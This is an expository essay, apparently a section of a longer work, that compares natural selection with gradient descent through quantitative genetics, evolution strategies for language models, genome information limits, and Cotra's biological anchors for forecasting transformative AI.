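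Suppose that beak length and beak depth in a population of finches each have a heritable variance of 1 square millimetre, with a covariance of 0.8. Longer beaks improve survival, with a selection gradient of 0.2 per millimetre, but depth has no effect on it. In one generation the average length rises by 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 millimetres. Average depth also rises, by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 millimetres, because it is inherited together with length.

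Gradient descent is the same equation with falling loss in place of rising fitness and a single learning rate in place of $G$. One can therefore read $G$ as a matrix of learning rates. A trait with a lot of heritable variance responds quickly to selection, a trait with none doesn't respond however strong the selection, and genetically linked traits tend to change together. The Adam optimizer is a little similar, since it adjusts the learning rate for each weight separately. To a first approximation, $G$ can turn the response away from the direction in which fitness rises fastest, but it can't make the population's fitness fall.

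An engineer chooses the learning rate, but a population inherits $G$ from past mutation and selection. Because $G$ keeps changing as the population evolves, biologists trust the equation more over a few generations than over thousands. The equation also assumes that inherited values follow a bell curve and that a beak's fitness does not depend on how common that beak is.

### What the Price equation adds

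A still more general equation comes from George Price, who worked on the mathematics of selection around 1970. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses it to put natural selection and machine learning in the same notation. For a trait $\theta$ and relative fitness $w$, which is an individual's fitness divided by the population average,

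$$\Delta\bar{\theta} = \text{Cov}(w,\theta) + E(w\,\Delta\theta)$$

The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term covers any change in the trait between parents and offspring.

Suppose half the finches in a population have 10-millimetre beaks, half have 12-millimetre beaks, and the long-beaked birds leave 10 per cent more offspring. The covariance between beak length and relative fitness is then about 0.048 millimetres. If poor food also leaves every chick's beak 0.02 millimetres shorter than its parent's, the average beak length rises by only 0.028 millimetres.

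Frank's next step is to draw the best straight line through a graph of fitness against the trait. The covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of that line. With many traits this becomes a matrix of covariances, $M$, multiplied by a list of slopes, $f$, which has the same form as Lande's equation. If the population clusters more and more tightly around its average, the slopes turn into an ordinary gradient, and the equation then describes a single network as well as a population. With additional terms for bias and noise, the full law is

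$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$$

The bias $b$ covers systematic changes that don't come directly from the slope. One is *momentum*, which carries part of the previous training step into the next. The methods differ mainly in $M$. In natural selection, $M$ is the variation present in the population. In Newton's method, a classical way of finding a minimum, $M$ is the inverse of the curvature, which makes steps short where the slope changes quickly. In plain gradient descent, $M$ treats all directions alike. Frank says the batch of examples gives SGD something like a population, because each step averages many slopes.

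Frank says that this law is at first only a notation for dividing up change, and that it is not an empirical hypothesis. Bayesian updating and the Kalman filter, a method for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements, also fit it. If nearly every method of learning fits, then the fact that SGD fits is no reason to expect SGD to behave more like evolution than like a Kalman filter.

The notation is more useful for showing how the two processes differ. Selection can change a population only in ways that its members already vary, so a useful trait that no finch has even slightly cannot spread until a mutation supplies it. Gradient descent can change any weight that affects the loss, even though it trains a single network and has no such variation to draw on. The shared equation also doesn't settle whether the two processes produce similar results. In *Circuit design in biology and machine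 learning* (2025), Frank asks how similar the circuits of organisms are to those of machine learning, and answers, "Mostly, we do not know."

### The cost of many weights

The theorem of Whitelam and colleagues compares the paths of two methods after rescaling time so that they run at the same speed. Without the rescaling, their speeds can differ enormously.

A simple example is a loss shaped like a round bowl, equal to half the squared distance from the minimum. Suppose a network with $N$ weights is at distance $R$ from the minimum. The slope there is $R$ and the downhill direction points straight at the minimum, so one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 reaches it.

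Now use mutation under the strict rule. One would like large mutations, since the average gain on a flat slope is $0.4s$. But the sides of the bowl curve upwards, and each mutation also moves the network sideways in $N-1$ directions at once. By Pythagoras, these sideways movements put the network further from the bottom by about

$$\frac{N s^2}{2R}$$

A mutation helps only if its downhill part is larger than this. If $s$ is too small, the network hardly moves. If $s$ is too large, nearly every mutation fails. The best compromise is $s \approx 1.2R/N$, at which about 27 per cent of mutations succeed and the average gain per trial is about

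$$0.2\,\frac{R}{N}$$

With 10,000 weights and a distance of 1, the best mutations change each weight by about 0.00012, and a trial brings the network closer by an average of 0.00002. It takes about 35,000 trials to halve the distance, and another 35,000 to halve it again. Mutations five times as large would succeed only about once in nine hundred trials. Calculating a gradient takes a few times as much computation as measuring the loss once, so using gradients is far more efficient here.

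The bowl example makes gradient descent look faster than it usually is, because real losses have long, narrow valleys in which it also needs many steps. But mutation does badly in these valleys too, and it still has to find by trial and error which way to change the weights, while the gradient gives the direction for every weight at once. The calculation explains why engineers who can compute a gradient nearly always use it, and why most of them expected mutation to be hopeless for networks with billions of weights.

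### Evolution strategies for language models

That expectation was too pessimistic. The search in the bowl is close to the original *evolution strategy* of the 1960s, which compared one parent with one mutated offspring. Later versions make many offspring and combine them. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied one of these versions to every weight of language models with half a billion to eight billion weights. They used a population of 30, whereas earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million weights.

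Each round begins with a parent model and 30 random mutations, $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_{30}$. The program adds each mutation to the parent, tests the resulting offspring on a set of problems, and works out how many standard deviations its score lies above or below the average of the group. With $Z_i$ for that number, $m$ for the size of the population and $\alpha$ for a step size, the new parent is

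$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

The update moves the parent towards the mutations of high-scoring offspring and away from those of low-scoring ones. The standardised scores $Z_i$ add up to zero, so apart from the step size this sum is the covariance between score and mutation. It is the selection term of the Price equation, with standardised scores in place of fitness.

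The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Qiu and colleagues compared their method with two common forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO, which estimate a gradient from the model's own scored answers. The evolution strategy did best on all seven models they tried, of which these are five:

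| Model | Correct before tuning | Best result with PPO or GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Countdown is a narrow task, and its reward comes only at the end of an answer, so the competing methods used noisy estimates of the gradient rather than the exact slope available in the bowl. Even so, a method that mutates seven billion weights at random should have made no progress if the loss were shaped like a round bowl.

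In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) tuned a seven-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles for 500 rounds and compared every offspring with its parent. At first, some offspring were better than the parent. After a while, all 30 were worse in almost every round, yet the parent kept improving.

Their explanation is that random mutations of billions of weights all have nearly the same length, so once the parent is fairly good, the curvature of the loss lowers every offspring's score by a similar amount. The scores still differ a little depending on how far each offspring moved in a useful direction, and subtracting the group average reveals those differences. Adding up the mutations, each weighted by its difference from the average, preserves the useful movement and cancels much of the movement in other directions. Taking a short step toward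 only the best of the 30 offspring also improved the model, but less. Much smaller mutations did produce some offspring better than the parent, but training went worse because the score varies irregularly over short distances, which hides the slope.

If every offspring in an asexual lineage is less fit than its parent and the parent dies, the lineage gets worse. The evolution strategy can still improve in that situation because it builds the next parent network from fractions of all 30 mutations, some of them reversed. Recombination in biology can also produce a descendant better than any existing individual, but it can't reverse the mutations of the unfit. Despite the method's name, the step that builds the next parent is closer to estimating a gradient than to natural selection.

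### How many dimensions count?

The cancellation is far from complete. Dailey and colleagues calculate that with seven billion weights and 30 offspring, each update moves the model about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. The model still works after such updates, so the loss must be almost flat in nearly all of those irrelevant directions.

For the cost of mutation, then, what matters is how many directions curve appreciably, and the number of weights is a poor guide to that. Dailey and colleagues express this through an effective rank. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the curvatures in the various directions,

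$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\cdots)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2+\cdots}$$

With 10,000 weights, the effective rank is 10,000 if the curvature is the same in every direction. If ten directions have a curvature of 1 and the other 9,990 have a curvature of 0.0001, the effective rank is about 12.

The population of 30 is weaker evidence of low dimension than it seems, because taking more, smaller steps can always make up for a small population. The total number of trials is more informative. The Sudoku run used 500 rounds of 30 offspring, or 15,000 trials. At a rate of $0.2R/N$ per trial, that many trials would cover less than a millionth of the distance to the bottom of a round bowl with seven billion weights, but about half the distance in a bowl with 4,000. This comparison is rough, since a puzzle score is not a distance, but it suggests an effective dimension nearer to thousands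 than to billions.

Work with gradients suggests the same thing. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) found that adjusting a small number of directions, each a combination of many weights, could tune common language models about as well as adjusting every weight. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a later experiment in which researchers taught a model mathematical reasoning tasks by changing just 13 numbers.

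*Hyper-ES* (2026) calls direct mutation ineffective and unstable at this scale, because in a space of billions of dimensions a random mutation is almost exactly at right angles to the direction that lowers the loss. With seven billion weights, the angle is typically within a thousandth of a degree of 90. The paper proposes searching a much smaller space, built from directions already known to reduce the loss. The geometry is right, but it doesn't follow that direct mutation must fail, because movement at right angles to the downhill direction does harm only where the loss curves. The worry about stability has more support. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model with half a billion weights got worse late in training with populations of 8 or 16 but kept improving with 32 or 64. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights did almost equally well with 16,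 32 or 64. If the number of weights determined how large a population is needed, the smallest model should have needed the smallest one.

All these language models had already been pre-trained by gradient descent. *Neural Thickets* suggests that pre-training helps to create the broad, flat region in which random changes do so little damage. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that large populations were necessary for pre-training itself. Dailey and colleagues trained a small image network from random weights with only 16 offspring per round, but it had 60,000 weights and an easy task, recognising handwritten digits. So far, evolution strategies have succeeded mostly at finishing training that gradient descent had nearly completed, whereas natural selection had no help from gradient descent.

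### What the equivalence leaves out

The basic theorem doesn't need the rule to reject every harmful mutation. It is enough that fitter variants are more likely to win, which brings it a little closer to biology. A proof of this kind still relies on several assumptions:

- the fitness of a genome never changes
- the genome is a list of continuous numbers of fixed length
- mutations are equally likely in every direction
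- mutations are vanishingly small
- a parent competes with one mutant at a time
- nothing passes between lineages.

Real genomes break the second condition, since DNA has four discrete letters and can grow or shrink. One can relax the last two conditions. Suppose a large population interbreeds freely, and each mutation is so slight that its advantage doesn't depend on which others are present. Each mutation will eventually either spread to everyone or disappear, and those that spread add up, on average, to a step along the gradient. This version allows for sex and for many mutations at once, but not for a population that splits into species.

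Some people take such proofs to mean that natural selection is mathematically equivalent to SGD. Critics object that the noise is different. In SGD it comes from the choice of examples, so it reflects the structure of the data. If every example that pushes one weight up pushes another up by twice as much, any batch of examples will move the two weights in that proportion, whereas random mutations move them independently. Defenders reply that a varying environment could produce correlated changes in evolution too, and that engineers already use many variants of gradient descent with different step sizes. That is true, but engineers invented the variants because such details affect the results. SGD also works well with steps much larger than the theorem allows.

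A more basic reason not to be too impressed is that the result would hold for many processes that nobody would call evolution. The proof assumes that mutations favour no direction and are too small for curvature to matter. The slope is then the only thing that distinguishes one direction from another, so any search that prefers improvements must follow it on average.

The simplification leaves out several important features of biological evolution. For example, a population can explore many different solutions at once, while a single network has only one set of weights at a time. Whitelam and colleagues note that more elaborate schemes, such as those with communicating populations, don't reduce to simple gradient descent.

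Recombination lets two useful mutations that arose in different birds end up in the same chick. Without it, the two lineages compete, and one of the mutations is usually lost unless it arises again. Recombination also affects how much information selection can gain in a generation. Gradient descent doesn't need recombination because each step adjusts all the weights together.

Drift is much stronger in nature than under the strict rule, which keeps every improvement. J. B. S. Haldane calculated in the 1920s that a new mutation with a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading through a large population. The rest are lost by chance while they are still rare. The lenient rule, which sometimes keeps harmful changes, captures part of this. So does the noise in SGD, since a small batch of examples, like a small population, is a limited sample. But the next batch can correct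 an error in one batch's estimate of the slope, whereas a lost mutation has to arise again.

Fitness can also depend on rivals. In the standard account of sex ratios, which Arthur retells, parents who have sons do well when males are rare and lose the advantage as sons become common. The population settles near equal numbers of males and females rather than climbing a fixed hill. Selection can even leave everyone worse off. A tree that outgrows its neighbours gets more light, but once all the trees are taller, each has used energy to grow a longer trunk and none gets more light than before. Training on a fixed set of text involves no such rivals, but *self-play* does, because a program learns a game against copies of itself and its opponents improve as it does.

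### Blind and directed variation

The remaining difference, that mutation is blind and gradient descent is not, is the hardest to remove. Arthur thinks that SGD is nonetheless a kind of selection, though not natural selection. He calls the broader category *cumulative selection* and gives three conditions for it:

1. The features of a system vary randomly over time.
2. Some states of the system last longer than others.
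3. A state lasts about as long as the states shortly before it did.

Lewontin's conditions are the special case in which the system is a reproducing population. But a population is not essential, as Arthur shows with a single lock that never reproduces. The lock has 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second until they are all right at once would need about $10^{25}$ years. If each wheel stays put once it is right, the lock opens within about ten minutes.

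On this account, a network's weights are the features, and random batches of data make them vary. Weights with a high loss usually have steep gradients and change quickly, while weights near a minimum change slowly and so last longer. A small learning rate keeps each state similar to the one before.

Arthur acknowledges that the variation in SGD is not wholly random, because the gradient biases it. He replies that including biased searches does little harm, and compares SGD to selective breeding, which meets Lewontin's conditions although nobody calls it natural selection. The comparison isn't close enough, because breeders still depend on mutation and recombination to supply the variants they choose from. SGD doesn't produce variants and discard the worse ones, so there is nothing to choose between.

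The three conditions may also be too easy to meet. A marble in a gently shaken bowl moves at random, stays longer near the bottom than on the sides, and is never far from where it was a moment ago. It seems to meet all three conditions, but few people would say that the bowl selects the marble's position. Arthur excludes some processes, such as random guessing and a sieve that sorts a fixed set of pebbles, so the category has some meaning. Including SGD in it means that SGD can build up an unlikely result from small changes, but that was already clear from SGD's results.

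SGD does not meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because it has no population whose members inherit their differences. How much this weakens an argument from evolution depends on which parts of evolution the argument uses. The fourth step of the argument from human goals requires only that the system's goals influence the process solely through their effect on the score, so it does not depend on populations or blind mutation. Gradient descent meets this requirement because it calculates every change from the loss.

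## How much information and computation does each process use?

Selection can act on a gene only through which organisms survive and reproduce, so evolution should gather information much more slowly than gradient descent. That information also has to be passed on in a genome, which can store far less than the brain that grows from it.

### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so holds 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits in all, or 750 megabytes. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compared this with the brain's wiring. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least a thousand synapses each, or some $10^{14}$ connections. Recording where one connection leads means picking one neuron out of $10^{11}$, which takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits. A complete list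 would need

$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

Listing the human brain's connections would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, even if the genome stored nothing else and the list left out how strong each connection is. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. The same calculation for the worm gives roughly 58,000 bits, which its genome could easily hold, and worms of one inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

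Zador concludes that mammalian genes encode rules for wiring a brain. A short rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire any number of neurons. Brains seem to reuse modules, and the cortex may consist largely of copies of one basic circuit.

Some of these rules produce behaviour with little or no learning. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Other rules prepare an animal to learn. Young rats form a mental map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, but its contents depend on where they go.

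The limit may even be useful, because a rule that must serve many parts of the brain is likely to be general. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* tested this in artificial networks by compressing their wiring into a much smaller description, and reports that the compression favoured simple, reusable circuits. Zador suspects that evolution could have relaxed the limit, since one lungfish species has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours. That is weak evidence, because very large genomes consist mostly of repeated DNA.

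GPT-3's weights take up 700 gigabytes, over 900 times the capacity of the human genome. A list of the brain's connections would be about 660 times the size of the weights. Size therefore doesn't settle whether weights correspond better to genes or to synapses.

### How fast selection adds information

Zador argues that evolution succeeded because it could draw on the lives of quadrillions of animals. Hardly any of that experience reaches the genome, and Pope's argument relies on this waste. Biologists have tried since the 1960s to calculate how much information the genome does gain.

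If each couple has four children and two survive to breed, selection at best picks out the better half of the children, which is one bit of choice. With $N$ children per couple, the limit that Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates from his 1995 paper is

$$\log_2 (N/2) \text{ bits per generation}$$

Sixteen children would allow 3 bits per generation. Worden counts information in the visible traits of a species. A species gains one bit, for instance, when it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed. If blue-eyed animals survive 20 per cent better and pass the colour straight to their young, it takes about 25 generations for 99 per cent of the species to have blue eyes, so the usual rate is far below the limit.

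Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, had reached a similar figure by a different method. He calculated the gain in information from the fitness that a population loses while a better gene replaces a worse one. He put that loss at 0.199 per generation in natural-logarithm units, which converts to 0.29 bits. At one generation a year, this adds up to about 140 million bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian, consistent with his own estimate of the order of $10^8$. That total would fill about 2 per cent of the human genome.

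The physicist David MacKay thought this limit was much too low for species that have sex. In *Why have sex?*, a chapter of his textbook on information theory, MacKay (2002) models each individual's genome as $G$ bits, each either good or bad. Fitness is the number of good bits. In every generation, the population doubles and the fitter half survives.

Without sex, new variation comes only from mutation. Once most bits are good, most mutations do harm, so the population can tolerate only about one mutation per genome and gains about one good bit per generation. With sex, each child gets a random mixture of its parents' bits. Some children have more good bits than their parents' average and some have fewer, but the average doesn't fall. For a genome of $G$ bits, the spread is proportional to $\sqrt{G}$, for the same reason that the number of heads in $G$ coin tosses varies by about $\sqrt{G}$,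 and selection raises the population's average by a similar amount each generation. For a genome of 1,000 bits that starts out half good, MacKay's formulas make every bit good after about 80 generations with sex and between one and two thousand without. For a genome of $10^8$ bits, $\sqrt{G}$ is 10,000, so sex allows a gain of roughly that many bits per generation.

Population size, now written $N$, sets another limit. Selection determines which of $2N$ children reproduce, and recording the outcome takes at most $2N$ bits.

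Worden replies that MacKay's model has nothing to do with real organisms. A protein's shape is not a sum of contributions from its letters, and a chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme fails. Fitness, he says, is at least a product of many factors. But a product alone would not change MacKay's result, because selection in his model depends only on which individuals rank in the top half. If every good bit multiplies fitness by the same amount, the ranking is the same as if every good bit added the same amount. Worden's objection works where genes depend on one another in more complicated ways. MacKay did simulate one such case, in which a pair of bits counted only if the two differed. Sex was a disadvantage at first because it broke up good pairs, though the sexual population eventually overtook the asexual one.

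Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, explain much of the disagreement. They measure information by how far selection makes evolution repeatable. If it strictly determines $n$ letters of the genome, so that a second run of evolution would produce the same ones, it has stored $2n$ bits. They prove that the gain per generation is at most

$$k\,N\,C$$

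where $N$ is the population size, $k$ is 1 without sex and 2 when selection acts on both parents, and $C$ measures how unequally individuals reproduce. When the inequality is slight, $C$ is about 0.72 times the variance in relative fitness. A sexual population of 10,000 with a variance of 0.01 could therefore gain up to 144 bits per generation.

Earlier limits were stricter because they left out chance. Slightly improving the odds of thousands of genes at once can store information up to $N$ times as efficiently as selecting strongly enough to make sure that a gene spreads. Hledík and colleagues' figure is an upper limit, and real populations may fall well below it. Biologists still disagree about what to count. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck, 2025) proposes another measure, based on how much one can learn about an environment from the organisms that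 live there.

The limit on how fast evolution can add information affects how one explains human intelligence. Worden argues that the brain's design can gain less than one bit per generation, or less than 13 kilobytes over 2 million years (about 100,000 generations). He concludes that our ancestors' brains gained very little new design in that time. If the higher limit is closer to the truth, his conclusion doesn't follow.

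### What one gradient step carries

A gradient step cannot carry more information about the world than the batch of data used to compute it. Suppose a language model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter. Each piece then provides about 2 bits of information that the model did not predict, so a batch of a million pieces provides about 2 million bits. GPT-3's gradient is a list of 175 billion numbers, but they are all computed from the same text, so the length of the list adds no information.

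Fifty batches of this size contain as many bits as Kimura thought selection had accumulated in 500 million years. Much of the text's information is trivial, such as the name a novelist chose for a character, and the network keeps only part of it. Selection stores a bit only if it makes some difference to survival. The figures therefore compare how fast information arrives, but are little guide to how useful it is.

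Training by reward is much closer to selection in this respect. If a program marks each answer right or wrong, each mark carries at most one bit, so a thousand answers provide at most a thousand bits, much as MacKay's $2N$ children provide at most $2N$. A mark averages a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds once in a thousand tries, the average is about 0.01 bits. This may be one reason why developers train models on text first and use reward later.

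### A child's words and a model's text

Children learn to talk from far less language than models do. A child hears a few million words a year, probably fewer than 100 million by early adolescence. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen 3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, the pieces that software splits text into. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times 100 million.

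The comparison makes the model look a little less efficient than it is, because the model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages. Children also get a great deal of information from sight and touch, and people answer them when they speak.

BabyLM, a contest that began in 2023, tests how much of the difference is necessary. Its two standard tracks limit entrants to 10 million or 100 million words, and the 2026 contest adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). After the first round, the organisers reported that, on the contest's own tests, the winning entries had outperformed models trained on trillions of words. One of these tests checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*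 (2026) describes the model that won on language tasks in the 10-million-word track in 2025. It learned by filling in hidden words and adjusted which words to hide as it trained.

A network can therefore learn much of English grammar from roughly a childhood's worth of words, and much of the text that companies use presumably goes towards knowledge and other skills. But the entrants had help that children don't get, since they could go through the text ten times with no limit on computation. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* treats this as useful because it isolates the effect of limited data. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39 per cent of the material in the first round resembled what children encounter. It also cites a study in English, French and German in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve grammar.

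*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) adds that with so little data, a model's results depend mostly on its architecture, optimiser and starting weights, so a successful BabyLM entry is partly evidence about its designers' choices. Evolution shaped the corresponding features of a child's brain, which is why Zador thinks training a network has to do the work of both evolution and learning.

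The genome's capacity limits what this head start can be. The genome holds less than one gigabyte, while 27 trillion words of plain text would take up more than 100 terabytes. If genes make up for the missing words, they must do it mainly by providing a better way to learn, because the genome is too small to store the content.

### Biology as a yardstick

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used quantities like these to forecast when AI would become *transformative*, meaning that many copies of one model would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She treated the brain as proof that a certain amount of computation can produce general intelligence, and asked when a developer could afford that much. She measured computation as the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a training run.

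The simplest of her "biological anchors" is a human lifetime. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is $10^{15}$ operations a second, and growing up takes 32 years, or about $10^9$ seconds:

$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

She thought this too low, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Adjusting for that raised the figure to about $10^{27}$. This still implied a substantial chance that a program like AlphaStar, which DeepMind had trained to play the video game StarCraft, would already have used enough computation to be transformative. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, a guide to the report, gives her final median as $10^{28}$.

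For evolution, Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that about $10^{21}$ animals were alive at any time, each with the brain of a nematode worm. The total is $10^{41}$ operations over roughly a billion years, or a few thousand operations per second for each animal.

The other anchors start from the brain's speed and use an estimate of how much data a network of that speed would need. That amount depends on the *horizon*, which is how long a model must run before one can tell whether a change to it helped. The horizon is a moment for predicting the next word, but it may be years for finding out whether a business plan works. One of these anchors also assumes that the model needs only as many weights as the human genome has bytes.

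| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome-sized set of weights, long horizon | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes to days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of weeks to decades | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| All of evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

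The remaining 10 per cent covered the possibility that every anchor was too low. Cotra then assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better methods would halve the computation needed every two or three years, and that spending would grow until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. These assumptions gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and nearly 80 per cent by 2100.

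### The dispute over the anchors

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole method, arguing that the amount of computation one process uses is a poor guide to how much a different process will need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers build a 20-watt computer. He also pointed to earlier failed forecasts, beginning in 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's computing power to predict strong AI by about 2010.

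Random mutation and gradient descent can need enormously different amounts of computation to train the same network, which supports his general point. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that he reluctantly offered an anchor of his own, somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. On Cotra's figures, that range spans at least thirteen powers of ten, which is too wide to serve as a forecast.

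Cotra had partly allowed for the objection in her report. She estimated when people could build transformative AI by training one very large model with known methods, which gives a rough latest date because someone might find a more efficient method first. She expected the field to find other routes eventually, so she thought her model underestimated the chance of transformative AI by later dates. She also thought it overestimated the chance by early dates, because of obstacles such as regulation. Yudkowsky answered that if known methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner, so a median of 2052 was too late.

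Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, defended the report on narrower grounds. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary on his blog Cold Takes, he called it the most informative forecast he knew of, with some caveats. He also drew two useful conclusions that depend on fewer of the report's assumptions, though neither gives a date for transformative AI. Models would probably reach a size comparable to the brain within about a decade, and even the most demanding anchors might become affordable this century.

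The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the forecast depended almost entirely on Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing. More broadly, he complained that an elaborate model can depend on one or two numbers that its author has hardly studied.

### The anchors in 2026

That complaint looks right in hindsight. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation. Progress has also come mostly from larger training runs, as she assumed, without the break in method that Yudkowsky expected. Her largest error was underestimating how fast methods would improve. She expected better methods to make the same computation about 1.3 times as effective each year, and the actual figure was about 3.0. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, where much of the easy progress had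 already been made, and had said that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

Developers also trained models for longer, which she had not modelled. Altogether, effective computation (the amount used, adjusted for better methods) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. With the corrected numbers, a later version of her model gives a date of about 2030.

Training GPT-3 took roughly $10^{23}$ operations in 2020. Training computation has since grown about 3.6-fold a year, which would put the largest runs of 2026 at around $2 \times 10^{26}$. This roughly fits Epoch AI's estimate of $5 \times 10^{26}$ for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. The anchors assume the methods of 2020, so a fair comparison also has to count six years of methods improving threefold a year, a factor of about 700. With that adjustment, the largest runs are equivalent to about $1.5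 \times 10^{29}$ operations using 2020 methods.

Developers have therefore passed the median of the lifetime anchor, but no model has yet had an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. This counts somewhat against that anchor, to which Cotra gave a weight of only 5 per cent. Reaching the next anchor, at $10^{32}$, would take nearly 700 times as much computation, or a little under three years at the recent rate of growth.

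The retrospective rules out the short-horizon anchor because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours. This confuses two kinds of horizon. Cotra's horizon is the time it takes to get feedback during training, while the tests the retrospective cites, by the research organisation METR, measure how long a task a finished model can complete. If models trained largely to predict the next word can do hours of work, quick feedback during training may be enough, which makes the short-horizon anchor more plausible.

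The choice of biological comparison affects the forecast date less than one might expect. The computation in all of evolution is 10^13 times that in one lifetime, but developers would cover that gap in about 13 years at 10.7-fold growth a year, or in about 23 years at the rate Cotra expected. According to the retrospective, her result would hardly have changed if she had kept only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

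The factor of 700 is also relevant to Yudkowsky's objection. He expected a new kind of method to reduce the computation needed for intelligence, but the reduction has come from many small improvements to the existing method. Over six years, these improvements reduced the computation needed for a given result from, for example, $10^{32}$ operations to about $10^{29}$.

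## Do the two processes find the same kinds of solution?

Training and evolution could produce similar solutions even though they use very different amounts of computation. Olah's case for comparing them relies on this. Researchers have compared both outcomes, such as the shape of a molecule or the labels a network gives to pictures, and the organisation of the parts that produce them. The resemblance is much better established for outcomes than for organisation.

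### Why simple outcomes turn up more often

Many genomes can produce the same trait, and many settings of a network's weights can produce the same behaviour. An RNA molecule 30 letters long has about $10^{18}$ possible sequences, which fold into only about 3 million patterns of bonds. An average pattern therefore has several hundred billion sequences, but some patterns have far more than others. If simple patterns have the most sequences, random changes will produce them more often. This is one source of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of a process to produce simple outcomes more often than complex ones that would work equally well.

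An imaginary genome of nine bits shows how this can happen. It builds a row of eight cells, each black or white. If the first bit is 0, the next four bits colour the left half of the row, the right half mirrors it, and the last four bits do nothing. If the first bit is 1, the other eight bits colour the cells one by one. Only one genome builds each asymmetric row, but 17 build each symmetric row, 16 that differ only in their four idle bits and one that sets every cell separately. Symmetric rows are only 16 of the 256 possible rows, about 6 per cent, but 272 of the 512 genomes build one, or 53 per cent. Random genomes would therefore produce symmetric rows about half the time even if symmetry had no advantage.

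Five bits matter for a symmetric row, and its probability is close to $2^{-5}$. Nine bits matter for an asymmetric row, which has a probability of $2^{-9}$. In 2018 Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived a general limit of this form for the probability of an outcome $x$:

$$P(x) \le 2^{-aK(x)-b}$$

$K(x)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the outcome $x$, which is the length of its shortest description. Nobody can calculate this exactly in general, so researchers use substitutes such as the length of a compressed version. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the rules that turn inputs into outcomes, but not on the outcome itself. With $a = 0.75$ and $b = 0$, the probability of an outcome is at most 1 in 8 if its complexity is 4, and at most about 1 in 33,000 if its complexity is 20.

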